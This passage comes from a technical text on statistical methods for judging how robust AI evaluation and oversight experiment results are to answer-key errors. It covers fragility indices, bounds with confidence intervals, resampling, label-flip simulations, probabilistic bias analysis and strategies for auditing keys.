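Medical researchers call a count like the five errors above a fragility index. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, define it as the smallest number of participants whose outcomes would have to change to reverse statistical significance. They credit Feinstein with a forerunner in 1990 and Walsh and colleagues with the modern version in 2014. Walsh's team found a median index of 8 across 399 trials from leading medical journals. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less, and in 53% the number of patients who dropped out exceeded the index. *Recurring low statistical robustness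 in orthopaedic surgery* reviewed 84 studies of fragility and found a typical index of 3 across 18 of them.

Whether a significant result has a fragility index can depend on the rules for changing outcomes. Walsh's procedure adds events, such as deaths or recoveries, to whichever group has fewer. Heston (2026) shows in *Nonattainability of the Fragility Index* that this sometimes can't make a significant result nonsignificant. Suppose 9 of 44 patients in one group have an event and 8 of 16 in the other. The second group has fewer events but a higher rate, so adding events to it makes the difference larger. Among all possible significant results with 60 patients, excluding those with equal event counts, 11.5% had no index under these rules, as did 2 of 82 published trials. The definition used by Alexander and colleagues avoids the problem by allowing changes in either group and in either direction.

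### The ellipse of insignificance

The usual fragility calculation changes outcomes in one group at a time. Grimes and Boonstra (2022), in *The ellipse of insignificance, a refined fragility index*, consider changes in both groups at once. Suppose *e*₁ of the *n*₁ people in the first group have an event, and *e*₂ of the *n*₂ people in the second. Now recode *x* events in the first group as non-events, and *y* non-events in the second group as events. With *n* people altogether and *E* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − *x* + *y* events after recoding, the result sits exactly at the 5% significance threshold of a chi-squared test when

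*n*[*n*₂(*e*₁ − *x*) − *n*₁(*e*₂ + *y*)]² / [*n*₁*n*₂*E*(*n* − *E*)] = 3.84.

On a graph of *x* against *y*, this equation describes a tilted ellipse. Every point on or inside it is a combination of errors that would make the result non-significant. For example, suppose 50 of 100 people in the first group have an event, compared with 10 of 100 in the second. The ellipse crosses the axes at 30.1 errors in the first group alone and 26.3 in the second alone. Its nearest point to the origin is 12.8 errors in the first group and 14.4 in the second.

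Grimes and Boonstra applied the method to a study that had reported more miscarriages among women with high exposure to magnetic fields (164 of 694) than among women with low exposure (36 of 219). Recoding fewer than two women would bring the result to the threshold, and the study's tables showed that its researchers had miscoded at least nine. The miscoding alone doesn't prove that there was no effect, since errors can go in either direction. Grimes and Boonstra also point to an implausible relation between dose and risk and the lack of a plausible biological mechanism, and they conclude that the finding was probably spurious.

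A strong test result doesn't guarantee a high tolerance for error. Grimes and Boonstra compare two invented experiments, each with 1,000 people per group and a chi-squared statistic of around 100. In the first experiment, 770 people in one group and 550 in the other have an event. In the second, 144 and 20 do. They calculate tolerances of 178 miscoded people for the first experiment and 99 for the second. The difference makes sense because the groups are 22 percentage points apart in the first experiment and 12.4 in the second.

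These tolerances are slightly too high, because Grimes and Boonstra add the two coordinates of the point on the ellipse nearest to the origin, and another point on the ellipse can have a smaller sum. Recoding 177 people in one group is enough to overturn the result in the first experiment, and 95 in the second (computed here).

The method also shows whether the errors expected from a known test would be enough to explain a result. If the test's sensitivity and specificity are known, the number of false events in the first group, minus the number of missed ones, is

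[(*n*₁ − *e*₁)(1 − specificity) − *e*₁(1 − sensitivity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In another invented example, two cities each screen 1,000 women for precancerous changes of the cervix. City A finds 113 cases and city B finds 24, a highly significant difference. But both cities have 20 true cases, and city B's count is lower because its test is more specific and gives few false alarms. City A's test has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, so the formula gives (88.7 − 28.25)/0.65, or 93 excess cases. By the ellipse, only about 74 errors in city A are enough to make the result lose significance. Oversight experimenters could make the same mistake if they scored two protocols against keys of different quality.

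The ellipse suits experiments that use different questions in each arm, where a wrong key changes only one judgment. If the scores of 84% and 74% came from two separate sets of 200 questions, four wrong keys would be enough to make the difference non-significant, and 20 would erase it (computed here). The McNemar calculation is the right one when both arms use the same questions. Grimes and Boonstra also warn that the chi-squared test can disagree with exact tests in small samples.

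### Objections to fragility measures

Many statisticians dislike the fragility index. Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, calculated it for 87 publications and concluded that it is little more than a transformed *p*-value. The index also loses information, since trials with *p*-values from 0.003 to 0.039 all had an index of 1. The paper quotes Porco and Lietman, who wrote that the index has every drawback of a *p*-value but is less useful.

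A related objection is that the index penalizes small trials. Schröder and colleagues describe two hypothetical trials with the same *p*-value of 0.02. In the small one, 1 of 100 treated patients and 9 of 100 controls have a bad outcome. In the large one, 200 of 4,000 treated patients and 250 of 4,000 controls do. The treatment is far more effective in the small trial, but the index is higher for the large one. A low index may also simply reflect how many patients the researchers chose to recruit. They often recruit just enough to detect the smallest effect that matters, so as not to expose more people than necessary to an unproven treatment.

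Defenders of the index have answered some of these criticisms. According to Grimes and Boonstra, Baer and colleagues found no evidence that planning a trial's size in this way makes *p*-values cluster near the threshold, and showed that well-designed trials don't always have a low index. Alexander and colleagues accept that the index and the *p*-value classify the same results as significant. But they argue that counting people makes the evidence easier to interpret, and that requiring a minimum index amounts to a stricter test.

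Alexander and colleagues raise a separate concern that the index may depend on very unusual participants. In their example, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls have an event. Changing seven outcomes would make the difference significant, but all seven would have to come from the 15 controls who had an event, less than 2% of the trial. Their stochastic fragility index instead finds the smallest number *k* for which more than half of all possible groups of *k* participants contain enough people to reverse the result. In the 200-question example, the ordinary index is five, but the stochastic index is 42 (computed here), because a random set of questions contains few of the 22 that could help overturn the result. The larger number is reassuring if the key's errors are scattered, but less useful if the key's author and the first protocol's judge tend to make the same mistakes.

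The critics are right that a count of errors needed to lose significance adds little to a *p*-value. Their objections are much weaker against the tipping point for the sign of a difference, which doesn't involve a significance threshold. This tipping point also reverses the ranking of the two hypothetical trials. Miscoding 8 of 200 patients (4%) would erase the difference in the small trial, but the large one would need only 50 of 8,000 (0.6%) (computed here). An oversight experimenter should report this tipping point first and treat the one for significance as a supplement.

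### Removing data instead of relabeling it

Another kind of robustness check removes data instead of changing it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied one to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Testing the removal of every possible set of votes would take too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. This method can miss reversals in the ranking, but the recalculation confirms those it finds.

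Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. By contrast, changing the leader on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The size of the lead also matters, since models with closer scores are easier to swap.

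A removal test understates the damage that wrong keys can do. If only the first protocol's judge matched the key on a question, removing the question cuts that protocol's lead by one, while correcting a wrong key cuts it by two. In the 200-question example, an analyst would have to remove 13 questions or correct five keys to make the McNemar test non-significant, and remove 20 questions or correct ten keys to erase the lead (computed here).

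Removal makes sense as a test when a question should never have been in the experiment, such as one with no right option, and relabeling makes sense when a question has a wrong key. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* ran both tests separately and found that its four larger increases would also remain after removing up to 5% of each year's records, with the smallest still at least 6.9 points.

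## Combining key error with sampling error

The bounds so far treat the measured scores as exact. But the questions in an experiment are usually a sample from a wider set, and a different sample would have produced different scores. To draw conclusions about the wider set, an analyst has to allow for sampling error and key error together.

Accounting for key error and sampling error separately can mislead. Suppose judges score 84% under one protocol and 74% under another, on separate sets of about 130 two-option questions. The measured difference is 10 points, with a standard error of 5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores key error, runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. If at most 2% of the keys are wrong, the bounds on the difference, which ignore sampling error, run from 6 to 14 points. Both ranges exclude zero, yet the two protocols could easily be equally good, because wrong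 keys could account for 4 points of the difference and sampling error for the other 6.

### Confidence intervals for bounds

The standard solution comes from Imbens and Manski's *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2004). The analyst estimates the lower and upper bounds, *L* and *U*, and moves each one outward by a multiple *z* of its standard error (SE):

*L* − *z* × SE(*L*) to *U* + *z* × SE(*U*).

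For a 95% interval, *z* is the number that satisfies

Φ(*z* + (*U* − *L*)/SE) − Φ(−*z*) = 0.95,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and SE is the larger of the two standard errors.

In the example, both bounds are the measured difference shifted by a fixed amount, so both have a standard error of 5 points. They are 8 points apart, or 1.6 standard errors, which makes *z* about 1.65. The interval therefore runs from −2.3 to 22.3 points. Because it includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that the first protocol is better. With ten times as many questions, the interval would run from 3.4 to 16.6. Adding more questions would narrow it further, but never past the range from 6 to 14.

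An ordinary 95% interval extends *z* = 1.96 standard errors each way because the estimate can miss in either direction. Here, if the true difference is at the lower end of the range, the interval will miss it almost only when the estimate is too high, because a miss in the other direction would require an estimate more than three standard errors too low. Almost all of the 5% allowance can therefore go to one side, which brings *z* close to 1.645. When ε is tiny, the interval can miss in either direction, and *z* rises toward 1.96. At an ε of 0.25%, *z* is 1.87, and an analyst who used 1.645 would capture the true difference only 92% of the time.

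This interval covers the true difference with a probability of at least 95%, wherever in the range that difference lies. Covering the whole range, from the lower bound to the upper, requires a wider interval. In the example, this wider interval uses a multiple of 1.96 and runs from −3.8 to 23.8 points. Covering the true difference is enough for most oversight experiments, since there is only one, and Obradović does the same for diagnostic tests. Covering the whole range makes sense when readers disagree about how the judges' errors relate to the key's, and the analyst wants one interval that works for all of them.

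Both intervals assume that ε cannot exceed 2%. If that ceiling is a 97.5% confidence limit from an audit, the analyst can allow a 2.5% chance that it is too low and another 2.5% for sampling error in the scores, which again requires a multiple of about 1.96.

Imbens and Manski's guarantee requires an unusually precise estimate of the range's width when the true range is very narrow. Stoye examined this condition in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2009) and constructed intervals that don't need it. Using those intervals makes no difference in the example, because the width is 4ε and the analyst sets ε instead of estimating it.

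A bigger problem arises when a bound is the smallest or largest of several estimates. If judges answer the same questions under both protocols, the true difference can't exceed either *d* + 2ε or the share of discordant questions, so the upper bound is the lower of these two limits. If ε is 2%, and on 2% of the questions in the wider set only the second judge matches the key, the two limits are equal. But in a sample of 200 questions, one will usually come out below the other, and choosing the lower one makes the upper bound about 0.8 percentage points too low on average (computed here).

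Moment-inequality methods deal with this by treating each limit as a separate condition. The analyst lists candidate values of the true quantity, tests each against all the conditions together, and keeps the values that the data don't clearly contradict. In Obradović's analysis of the COVID-19 antigen test, the assumption of shared errors leads to six inequalities for the test's sensitivity and one equation linking sensitivity to specificity. Obradović tests a fine grid of values with a procedure by Romano, Shaikh and Wolf, and provides the code.

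### Resampling by question

All of these intervals depend on the standard error, which is usually too small if several judges answered each question and the analyst treats their judgments as independent. Suppose four judges each answer the same 50 questions correctly, but the key is wrong on two of them. Each key error makes four correct answers count as wrong, so the score is 96%.

The analyst can estimate the standard error with a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. Drawing 200 individual judgments for each sample gives a standard error of 1.4 points, while drawing 50 whole questions, each with all four of its judgments, gives 2.8 points. The larger figure is the right one because the four judgments on a question share one key, so each wrong key affects all four and moves the score by 2 points.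 Another set of 50 questions could easily contain no wrong keys, or four. Drawing individual judgments misses some of this variation because it treats each judgment as if it had its own key.

If both protocols use the same questions, the analyst should keep each question's judgments under the two protocols together when resampling, and recalculate the bounds in every resample. When a few judges each answer many questions, the analysis also has to account for correlation between judgments by the same person.

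The same reasoning applies to other groups of related answers. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested whether AI models told to act as professionals, such as neurosurgeons, would acknowledge being AI when asked about their expertise. Each conversation contained four questions, and later answers could build on earlier ones, so Diep resampled whole conversations. Diep also warns that a bootstrap interval can have zero width when every conversation in a group has the same outcome. A judge who matched the key on every question in a small experiment would therefore appear to have no sampling error.

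Repeated answers to the same question may add little information. In *BigO(Bench)*, language models had 20 attempts at predicting how each program's running time grows with input size. Resampling the 311 problems gave a model's score a standard deviation of 1.89 points, while resampling the attempts gave only 0.14. Human judges probably differ from each other more than one model's attempts do, but an experimenter who can collect more judgments should still consider adding questions before adding judges.

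### Simulations that flip labels at random

Several recent papers test their conclusions with random flips, as *XL-SafetyBench* did in 1,000 simulations. The flip rates were based on how often the AI judge disagreed with human annotators, which was on 17.1% of 700 responses to harmful prompts and 12.4% of 350 responses about cultural sensitivities. One version doubled the assumed rates for five of the ten countries. The average rank correlation with the original order of the models was between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. Another main finding was that locally developed models that resisted more attacks also tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies. The flips barely changed that correlation, which went from −0.810 to an average of −0.806. Large gaps between models probably helped keep the rankings stable, since attacks on the ten leading models succeeded between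 2.8% and 98.8% of the time.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used AI models to label who contributed what in 638 conversations between people and AI systems. They then simulated errors in these labels at rates of up to 30%, running 300 simulations at each rate. Each simulated error was one of seven kinds they had found when checking labels by hand, such as crediting a contribution to the wrong speaker. Three of their four main findings held in every simulation. The fourth, that the AI's indirect influence on users' requirements grows during a conversation, held in all the simulations at a 5% error rate and in 86% of those at 30%.

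The simulations improved on blind flipping by using kinds of error that had occurred, but they still placed those errors at random. In the hand-checked sample, some of the mistakes gave the user the main credit for requirements that the AI had worked out from a broad goal. The finding that users do most of the goal-setting held in every simulation, but mistakes that consistently favor users would exaggerate it, and simulations that place errors at random can't show by how much.

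The simulations in *BigO(Bench)* also tested errors that all point the same way. A random error could replace a label with any other class of growth. A pessimistic error replaced it with the next class up, meaning slower or using more memory, and an optimistic error replaced it with the next class down. Each of the 1,000 repetitions compared results with and without label errors on the same resampled problems, which separates the effect of the label errors from sampling error. The table shows how many pairs of models changed order when the target was to alter 15% of the labels.

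| Direction of error | Predicting running time (45 pairs) | Predicting memory use (66 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic | 2 | 9 |

With optimistic errors in the memory labels, Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5%, while the other eleven models' scores fell by between 0.4% and 6.7%. About 60% of Llama 4 Scout's original mistakes were exactly one class below the label, a larger share than for any other model, so moving labels down by one class turned many of those mistakes into matches. Llama 4 Scout therefore had a higher wrong-key agreement rate than the other models, a kind of problem that random flips can't reveal.

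The flip rate can be misleading too. The software that produces the labels in *BigO(Bench)* gave the same class about 97% of the time when researchers reran it on the same programs, but it agreed with human annotators on only 84% of a sample of running-time labels. Repeated runs detect only the errors that vary from run to run, so a simulation that flips 3% of labels based on this test leaves out every mistake the software makes consistently.

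Real label errors may also be related to a model's training. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the rankings of image classifiers may have changed dramatically on mislabeled pictures because the classifiers had overfitted to the test labels or to errors in the training labels. *BigO(Bench)* argues that its comparisons avoid this problem because the models had never seen its labels. This argument is reasonable for learned mistakes, but a model can also share a labeler's mistakes without seeing the labels, for example if both misread the same feature of a program.

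### Why added noise is not a correction

A random-flip simulation can also move the estimate further from the true result, although its output is easy to mistake for that result. Suppose 7.5% of the keys in an experiment are wrong and the errors are independent, so a true difference of 11.8 points is measured as 10. Flipping another 7.5% of the keys at random shrinks the difference to 8.5, which is roughly what the experimenter would have measured with an even worse key.

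Simulation-extrapolation, which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, uses added noise to correct an estimate. The analyst adds increasing amounts of noise, tracks how the estimate changes and extends the trend back to zero error. To apply this to an answer key, the analyst would still need to know the key's error rate, and the key's errors would have to be unrelated to the judge's mistakes.

A related mistake is to treat the spread of the simulated results as the whole uncertainty from label errors. In *BigO(Bench)*, label errors at a 15% rate contributed a standard deviation of 1.10 points to scores for predicting running time, compared with 1.89 points from the choice of problems. The 1.10 figure measures only how much a score varies from one random set of flips to the next. It excludes the average shift, a drop of about 14% in every model's score under random flips, and the larger shifts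 that could occur if the errors were related to a model's mistakes. An analyst who combined the two standard deviations into one confidence interval would therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

### Drawing error rates from a distribution

Epidemiologists have another way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, called probabilistic bias analysis. Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* describes the steps. The analyst chooses probability distributions for the sensitivity and specificity of the recorded labels, draws one value from each, and uses these values to calculate the chance that each label is right. The analyst then reclassifies every record at random according to those chances and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a simulation interval. To include sampling error, the analyst also shifts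 each result by a random amount scaled to the standard error. The method does correct the estimate, because it works back from the recorded labels toward the true ones.

For two protocols and independent key errors, the procedure amounts to drawing a value of ε and dividing *d* by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 7.5%, a difference of 10 points with a standard error of 5 becomes 11.8 with a standard error of 5.9, so the estimate is still two standard errors from zero. Columbia Public Health cites a general version of this result by Greenland and Gustafson (2006), that correcting for independent errors can make an effect look larger but doesn't make its direction any more certain.

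Diep applied probabilistic bias analysis to an AI judge that checked whether models acknowledged being AI. Diep used the judge's errors on 200 hand-labeled answers to build distributions for two error rates. The rate of reporting an acknowledgment where there was none averaged 9.0%, and the rate of missing a real one averaged 2.6%. On the first question, the judge found an acknowledgment in 35.4% of answers from models acting as financial advisors and 3.8% from those acting as neurosurgeons, a difference of 31.6 points. Over 10,000 draws, the median corrected difference was 30.1 points, with an interval from 24.0 to 33.6.

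That interval leaves out sampling error, as Diep says. Each draw also used the same error rates for both groups, so the correction could not reverse their order. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because a judge that wrongly saw acknowledgments in 9% of the answers without one should have recorded more than 3.8% for the neurosurgeons. The average error rates imply a true figure of −5.9%, which the analysis replaces with zero. Either 9% is too high in general, or the judge made fewer of these mistakes on the neurosurgeons' answers, which would violate the assumption of equal error rates.

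The agreement gap, δ, would raise the same issue in an oversight experiment. Suppose the measured difference is 10 points and every value of ε from 0 to 7.5% is equally likely. The table shows the simulation intervals we computed under several assumptions about δ, leaving out sampling error.

| Assumption about the agreement gap | 95% simulation interval for the true difference |
|---|---|
| Key errors are independent | 10.0 to 11.7 points |
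| Any value from −1 to 1 is equally likely | −0.5 to 20.5 points |
| Any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | −1.8 to 9.9 points |
| Any value from −1 to 0 is equally likely | 10.1 to 21.8 points |

The bounds, which require no assumption about δ, are −5 and 25 points. An analyst who made the second assumption in the table could report a 97% probability that the first protocol is better. But the scores contain no information about δ, so this probability comes from the chosen distributions, and more judgments would not make it more reliable. A reader who saw only the final interval could not know this.

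Bounds, by contrast, treat an agreement gap of 1 the same as a gap of 0.1, even though the larger gap is much less plausible. A probability distribution can give the larger gap less weight, and is worth using when there is evidence to support it. Columbia Public Health notes that researchers have no agreed way to choose such distributions, but considers the method valuable because it forces them to state their assumptions. An analyst who uses it should therefore show how the interval changes under different distributions for δ, and also report the bounds with their own confidence interval. With a standard error of 5 points, the confidence interval for the bounds would run from −13.2 to 33.2 points.

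## Checking part of the key to narrow the range

Checking the key narrows the part of the range that comes from key error, which collecting more judgments doesn't do. Experts rarely have time to check every question, so the analyst has to choose which ones to give them.

### Which questions to check first

When both protocols use the same two-option questions, reviewers should start with the discordant ones. The earlier example of 200 questions had 24 of these. Only the first protocol's judge matched the key on 22 of them, and only the second's did on the other two. Suppose reviewers check all 24, which is 12% of the key, and find wrong keys on three of the 22 and on neither of the two. The first judge was then right on 19 of the 24 and the second on five, so the first protocol leads by 14 questions, or 7 points instead of 10. If the reviewers are right, this is the exact difference for these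 200 questions, whatever the error rate in the rest of the key.

The accuracy of each protocol is still uncertain, because both judges may have given the same wrong answer as the key on some of the other 176 questions. If at most eight of the 200 keys are wrong, there could be up to five more errors, which would put true accuracy between 80% and 85% under the first protocol and between 73% and 78% under the second. The difference stays at 7 points because an error on a question where the judges agree changes both accuracies by the same amount.

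Medical researchers use a similar cancellation when they can't give everyone a definitive examination. In *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, the reference standard was available only for patients with at least one positive screening test. Such data give the ratio of two tests' sensitivities but not either sensitivity by itself, because a case that both tests miss lowers the two sensitivities in the same proportion. The researchers also reported absolute figures, reasoning that patients who tested negative on all three tests almost never had the disease.

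Other kinds of comparison need more checks. With four options, reviewers should also look at questions where the two judges gave different answers and both were marked wrong. For F1 scores, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues show that two numbers remain unknown after reviewers check the disagreements: the number of real positives among the items both classifiers call positive, and the number among those both call negative. If the resulting bounds don't show which classifier is better, reviewers have to check items on which the two agree.

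### Bounds for a partly checked key

If reviewers check only some of the questions, the analyst adds what they found to the worst cases for the rest. For one protocol, let *r* be the share of all questions that reviewers checked and the judge got right. Let *m* be the share that they did not check and on which the judge matches the key, and η the largest share that could be both unchecked and wrongly keyed. Then

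*r* + *m* − η ≤ *p* ≤ *r* + *m* + η,

except that the lower limit can't fall below *r*, and the upper limit can't exceed *r* plus the share of unchecked questions.

For the difference between two protocols on the same two-option questions, let *D*′ be the first protocol's lead on the checked questions, as a share of all questions. Let *b*′ and *c*′ be the shares of all questions that are unchecked and on which only the first or only the second judge matches the key. Then

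*D*′ + *b*′ − *c*′ − 2 min(η, *b*′) ≤ *D* ≤ *D*′ + *b*′ − *c*′ + 2 min(η, *c*′).

A few checks may not improve the worst case. Suppose up to eight keys are wrong, and reviewers check 12 of the 22 questions that favor the first protocol and find no errors. All eight wrong keys could still be among the other ten, so the lower limit on the lead remains 2 points. The limit starts to rise only when fewer than eight of the 22 are left unchecked.

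If four or more of the 22 keys were wrong, 12 questions chosen at random would include at least one with a wrong key about 97% of the time. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most three are wrong and that the first protocol leads by at least 7 points (computed here). This argument depends on random selection, so it fails if the reviewers picked the 12 questions that were easiest to check.

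Random checks of the agreed questions narrow the range for each protocol's accuracy. If reviewers have checked all 24 discordant questions and then find no key errors in a random 60 of the other 176, they can be 95% confident that at most seven of those 176 keys are wrong. The first protocol's true accuracy is then between 79% and 86%. This range doesn't depend on an assumed ceiling for ε.

Economists have used a similar approach with survey answers, bounding the employment gap between people with and without disabilities when only some people's disability status is verified. According to *Disability and Employment* (2002), several studies had found large errors in reported disability that were related to whether people had jobs, while others had found little evidence of this.

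*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* automates the choice of what to check. One of its datasets consists of wildlife records from Kenya, which landowners could use to earn conservation payments. The biodiversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts checked them. Some errors change the score much more than others. For example, labeling a cow as a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common, related species has little effect. The method predicts how likely each group of labels is to be wrong and how much corrections would change the score, then directs experts to the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty. Across five scores more complicated than an average, it needed 36% to 71% fewer checks than random selection.

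Every question must have some chance of being selected, and the analyst must weight the results to correct for uneven sampling. For example, if reviewers check every discordant question and a random quarter of the agreed ones, each error found among the agreed questions counts as four.

### Checking only the judge's apparent mistakes

Reviewing only the questions that the judge seems to have got wrong can raise the judge's score but never lower it. Reviewers may be drawn to these questions because these are where complaints about the key are likely.

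Suppose a judge matches the key on 168 of 200 two-option questions, a score of 84%. The key is wrong on 15 questions, and the judge matched it on seven of those and disagreed with it on eight. Reviewers who check only the 32 mismatches will find the eight and raise the score to 88%, but they will miss the seven wrong answers scored as correct. The judge's true accuracy is 84.5%, so the audit increases the error from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

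In general, a one-sided audit changes the score from *a* to *a* + ε(1 − *q*), which exceeds true accuracy by ε*q*. If *q* is between 1/3 and 1, the audited score is further from true accuracy than the original score was (computed here). When two protocols have different questions but the same key error rate, auditing both in this way changes the measured difference from *d* to *d* − εδ. The true difference is *d* − 2εδ, so the audits remove only half of the distortion.

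Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, warns against it in guidance that gives an example of 220 people. A new test agrees with an imperfect reference test on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect test then shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, and counting those eight as agreements raises the figure to 99.5%. But the new test and the reference test were both wrong about seven of the people on whom they agreed, so the new test was right for 212 people, or 96.4%. Even settling the nine disagreements by coin flip would raise apparent agreement, to 98% on average (computed here). The FDA says that an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the cases on which the tests agree.

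Comparing two judges' accuracy only requires checking the key on questions where the judges disagree. Estimating how accurate each judge is also requires checking some of the questions where they agree, because a judge that gives the same wrong answer as the key is marked correct.

Some studies still check only the disagreements, despite these warnings. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that this is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. But *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm*, a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, had doctors review only the cases where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed. Any clot that both had missed therefore counted as a correct negative.

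Reviewing only the labels that software flags also misses problems. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, crowd workers checked the ImageNet labels that an algorithm had flagged and confirmed errors in about 6% of the whole set. Experts later examined 1,000 unflagged images and found problems with 16%. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, this raised the paper's estimate to nearly 20%. But most of the additional problems were less clear-cut than a wrong key. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a label that the experts would have replaced with the algorithm's suggestion, while 9.1% showed objects from more than one category.

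### How much corrections change scores and rankings

Guo measured how much the method of correction matters, using images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that an image classifier had failed to identify. Of the 5,464 images that also had careful human labels, Guo found that 32% had no correct answer among those the key accepted.

Guo first tried lenient rescoring, which adds the correct answers but still accepts the original ones. The best of 103 models saw its score rise from 62.5% to 70.5%. Like a one-sided audit, this method gives models credit for answers that the old labels wrongly rejected but never removes credit for matching a wrong label.

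Strict rescoring accepts only the categories that people found in the picture, and it covers the 4,767 pictures that contain at least one of ImageNet's categories. On those pictures, the same model's score went from 64.3% to 65.3% (95% interval for the change: −0.2 to 2.2 points). The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes. Lenient rescoring of the same pictures would have added about nine points (computed here).

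Guo also corrected an earlier version of the analysis, which compared the strict score on 4,767 pictures with the original score on all 5,464 and found a gain of 2.7 points. About 1.7 points of that came from leaving out the pictures with no ImageNet category, on which the model had scored lower. A fair comparison uses the same questions before and after correction.

Rankings changed less than scores. Under strict rescoring, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.93, so about 3.5% of model pairs swapped order (computed here). The top ten models moved by up to two places.

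One broader conclusion did reverse. Guo tested whether 22 models trained on captioned images did better on ImageNet-Hard than their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures would predict. They did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original answers, but 2.1 points better with lenient corrections. However, AI judges had supplied many of those corrections. On the half of the collection that people had relabeled, the models still did worse than predicted, though the corrections reduced the gap from 12.5 points to 8.4.

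The 2021 corrections in *Pervasive Label Errors* changed the models' ranking on the mislabeled pictures but not their overall ranking. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large model, fell from first of 34 to 29th on those pictures, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first.

The paper then looked for the error rate at which such reversals would affect the overall ranking. It raised the share of originally mislabeled pictures by removing correctly labeled ones at random, and scored the models against corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. This tipping point is more realistic than a worst case because it uses the models' actual answers to mislabeled pictures, but it assumes any additional errors would resemble those reviewers had already found.

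### Reviewers who repeat the key's mistakes

Reviewers checking the key may miss an error for the same reason that the key's author made it. If they missed one error among the 24 discordant questions in the example, the true difference would be 6 or 8 points instead of 7, depending on which protocol's judge had matched the incorrect answer.

Experimenters can measure reviewers' errors by giving them some questions whose answers are already certain. Guo mixed 30 pictures with known answers into one annotator's work. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted four of the 14 wrong ones on which they reached a decision. In the part of ImageNet-Hard without a human relabeling, the annotator had judged 41% of the labels wrong. Adjusting for missed errors raises that figure to 57%. However, 14 pictures are too few to measure the miss rate well, and its exact 95% confidence interval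 is 8% to 58% (computed here).

Guo also repeated some pictures, and the annotator gave the same answer both times on all 12 that they decided twice. So a reviewer can be consistent and still miss more than a quarter of the errors.

The test questions also have to resemble the ones under review. Guo had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, act as reviewers and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. They caught 68% of the wrong labels in a set chosen to resemble the difficult pictures, but only 40% in a sample from ImageNet-Hard. In ImageNet-A, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. An experimenter who relied on the 68% figure would have badly underestimated the errors in the other two sets.

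Reviewers should not know which answer the judge gave. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* explains that when people interpret one test knowing the result of another, their interpretation tends to agree with that result. In one study of police officers' ability to recognize drug use, the officers knew in advance which categories of drugs the subjects might have taken. The doctors who settled disagreements in the blood clot study could see the software's output, which may have inclined them to agree with it.

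In an oversight experiment, reviewers should not see the protocol, the judge's answer or the transcript, since an argument that misled the judge could mislead them too. They should also answer each question before they see the key. They can then read the key and its author's explanation, and the analyst can report how often reviewers changed their minds. Mixing in some agreed questions keeps reviewers from assuming that every question is suspect and provides the random checks needed to estimate each protocol's accuracy.

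### When reviewers disagree

Even careful reviewers often disagree. In the expert review of ImageNet, at least two people examined each of 1,934 images, spending over a minute per label on average, and they agreed on 77%. All the experts then discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. The crowd workers had instead voted, and a label stood if at least three of five workers saw the labeled object in the picture.

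Both rules produce a single answer without showing how doubtful it is. *Pervasive Label Errors* notes that some corrections were mistaken even when all five workers supported them. The choices offered can also affect the answer. Workers picked the algorithm's suggested replacement for 24.7% of the flagged images, compared with 17.7% for the experts, who more often said that neither label fit.

It is safer to keep the disputed questions separate and calculate the result both ways. For example, the 10% error rate that Guo's annotator found in ImageNet-A excludes 60 of the 200 pictures, which the annotator marked as unclear. Counting all 60 labels as correct gives 7%, and counting them all as wrong gives 37%. The FDA suggests a similar pair of calculations as one option for medical tests with equivocal results.

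In the 200-question example, suppose reviewers find three wrong keys among the 22 questions and can't agree on two others. The first protocol leads by 7 points if both disputed keys are right and by 5 if both are wrong. If the reviewers decide that either option is defensible on both disputed questions, both judges deserve credit. Each disputed key then lowers the lead by one question instead of two, which leaves a lead of 6 points.

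### Using other information about each question

An analyst can also narrow the range without checking individual keys, by using other evidence about which answers are likely to be right. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for evaluating classifiers trained on weak labels instead of true ones. Weak labels are cheap but unreliable, and come from simple rules, crowd workers or AI models.

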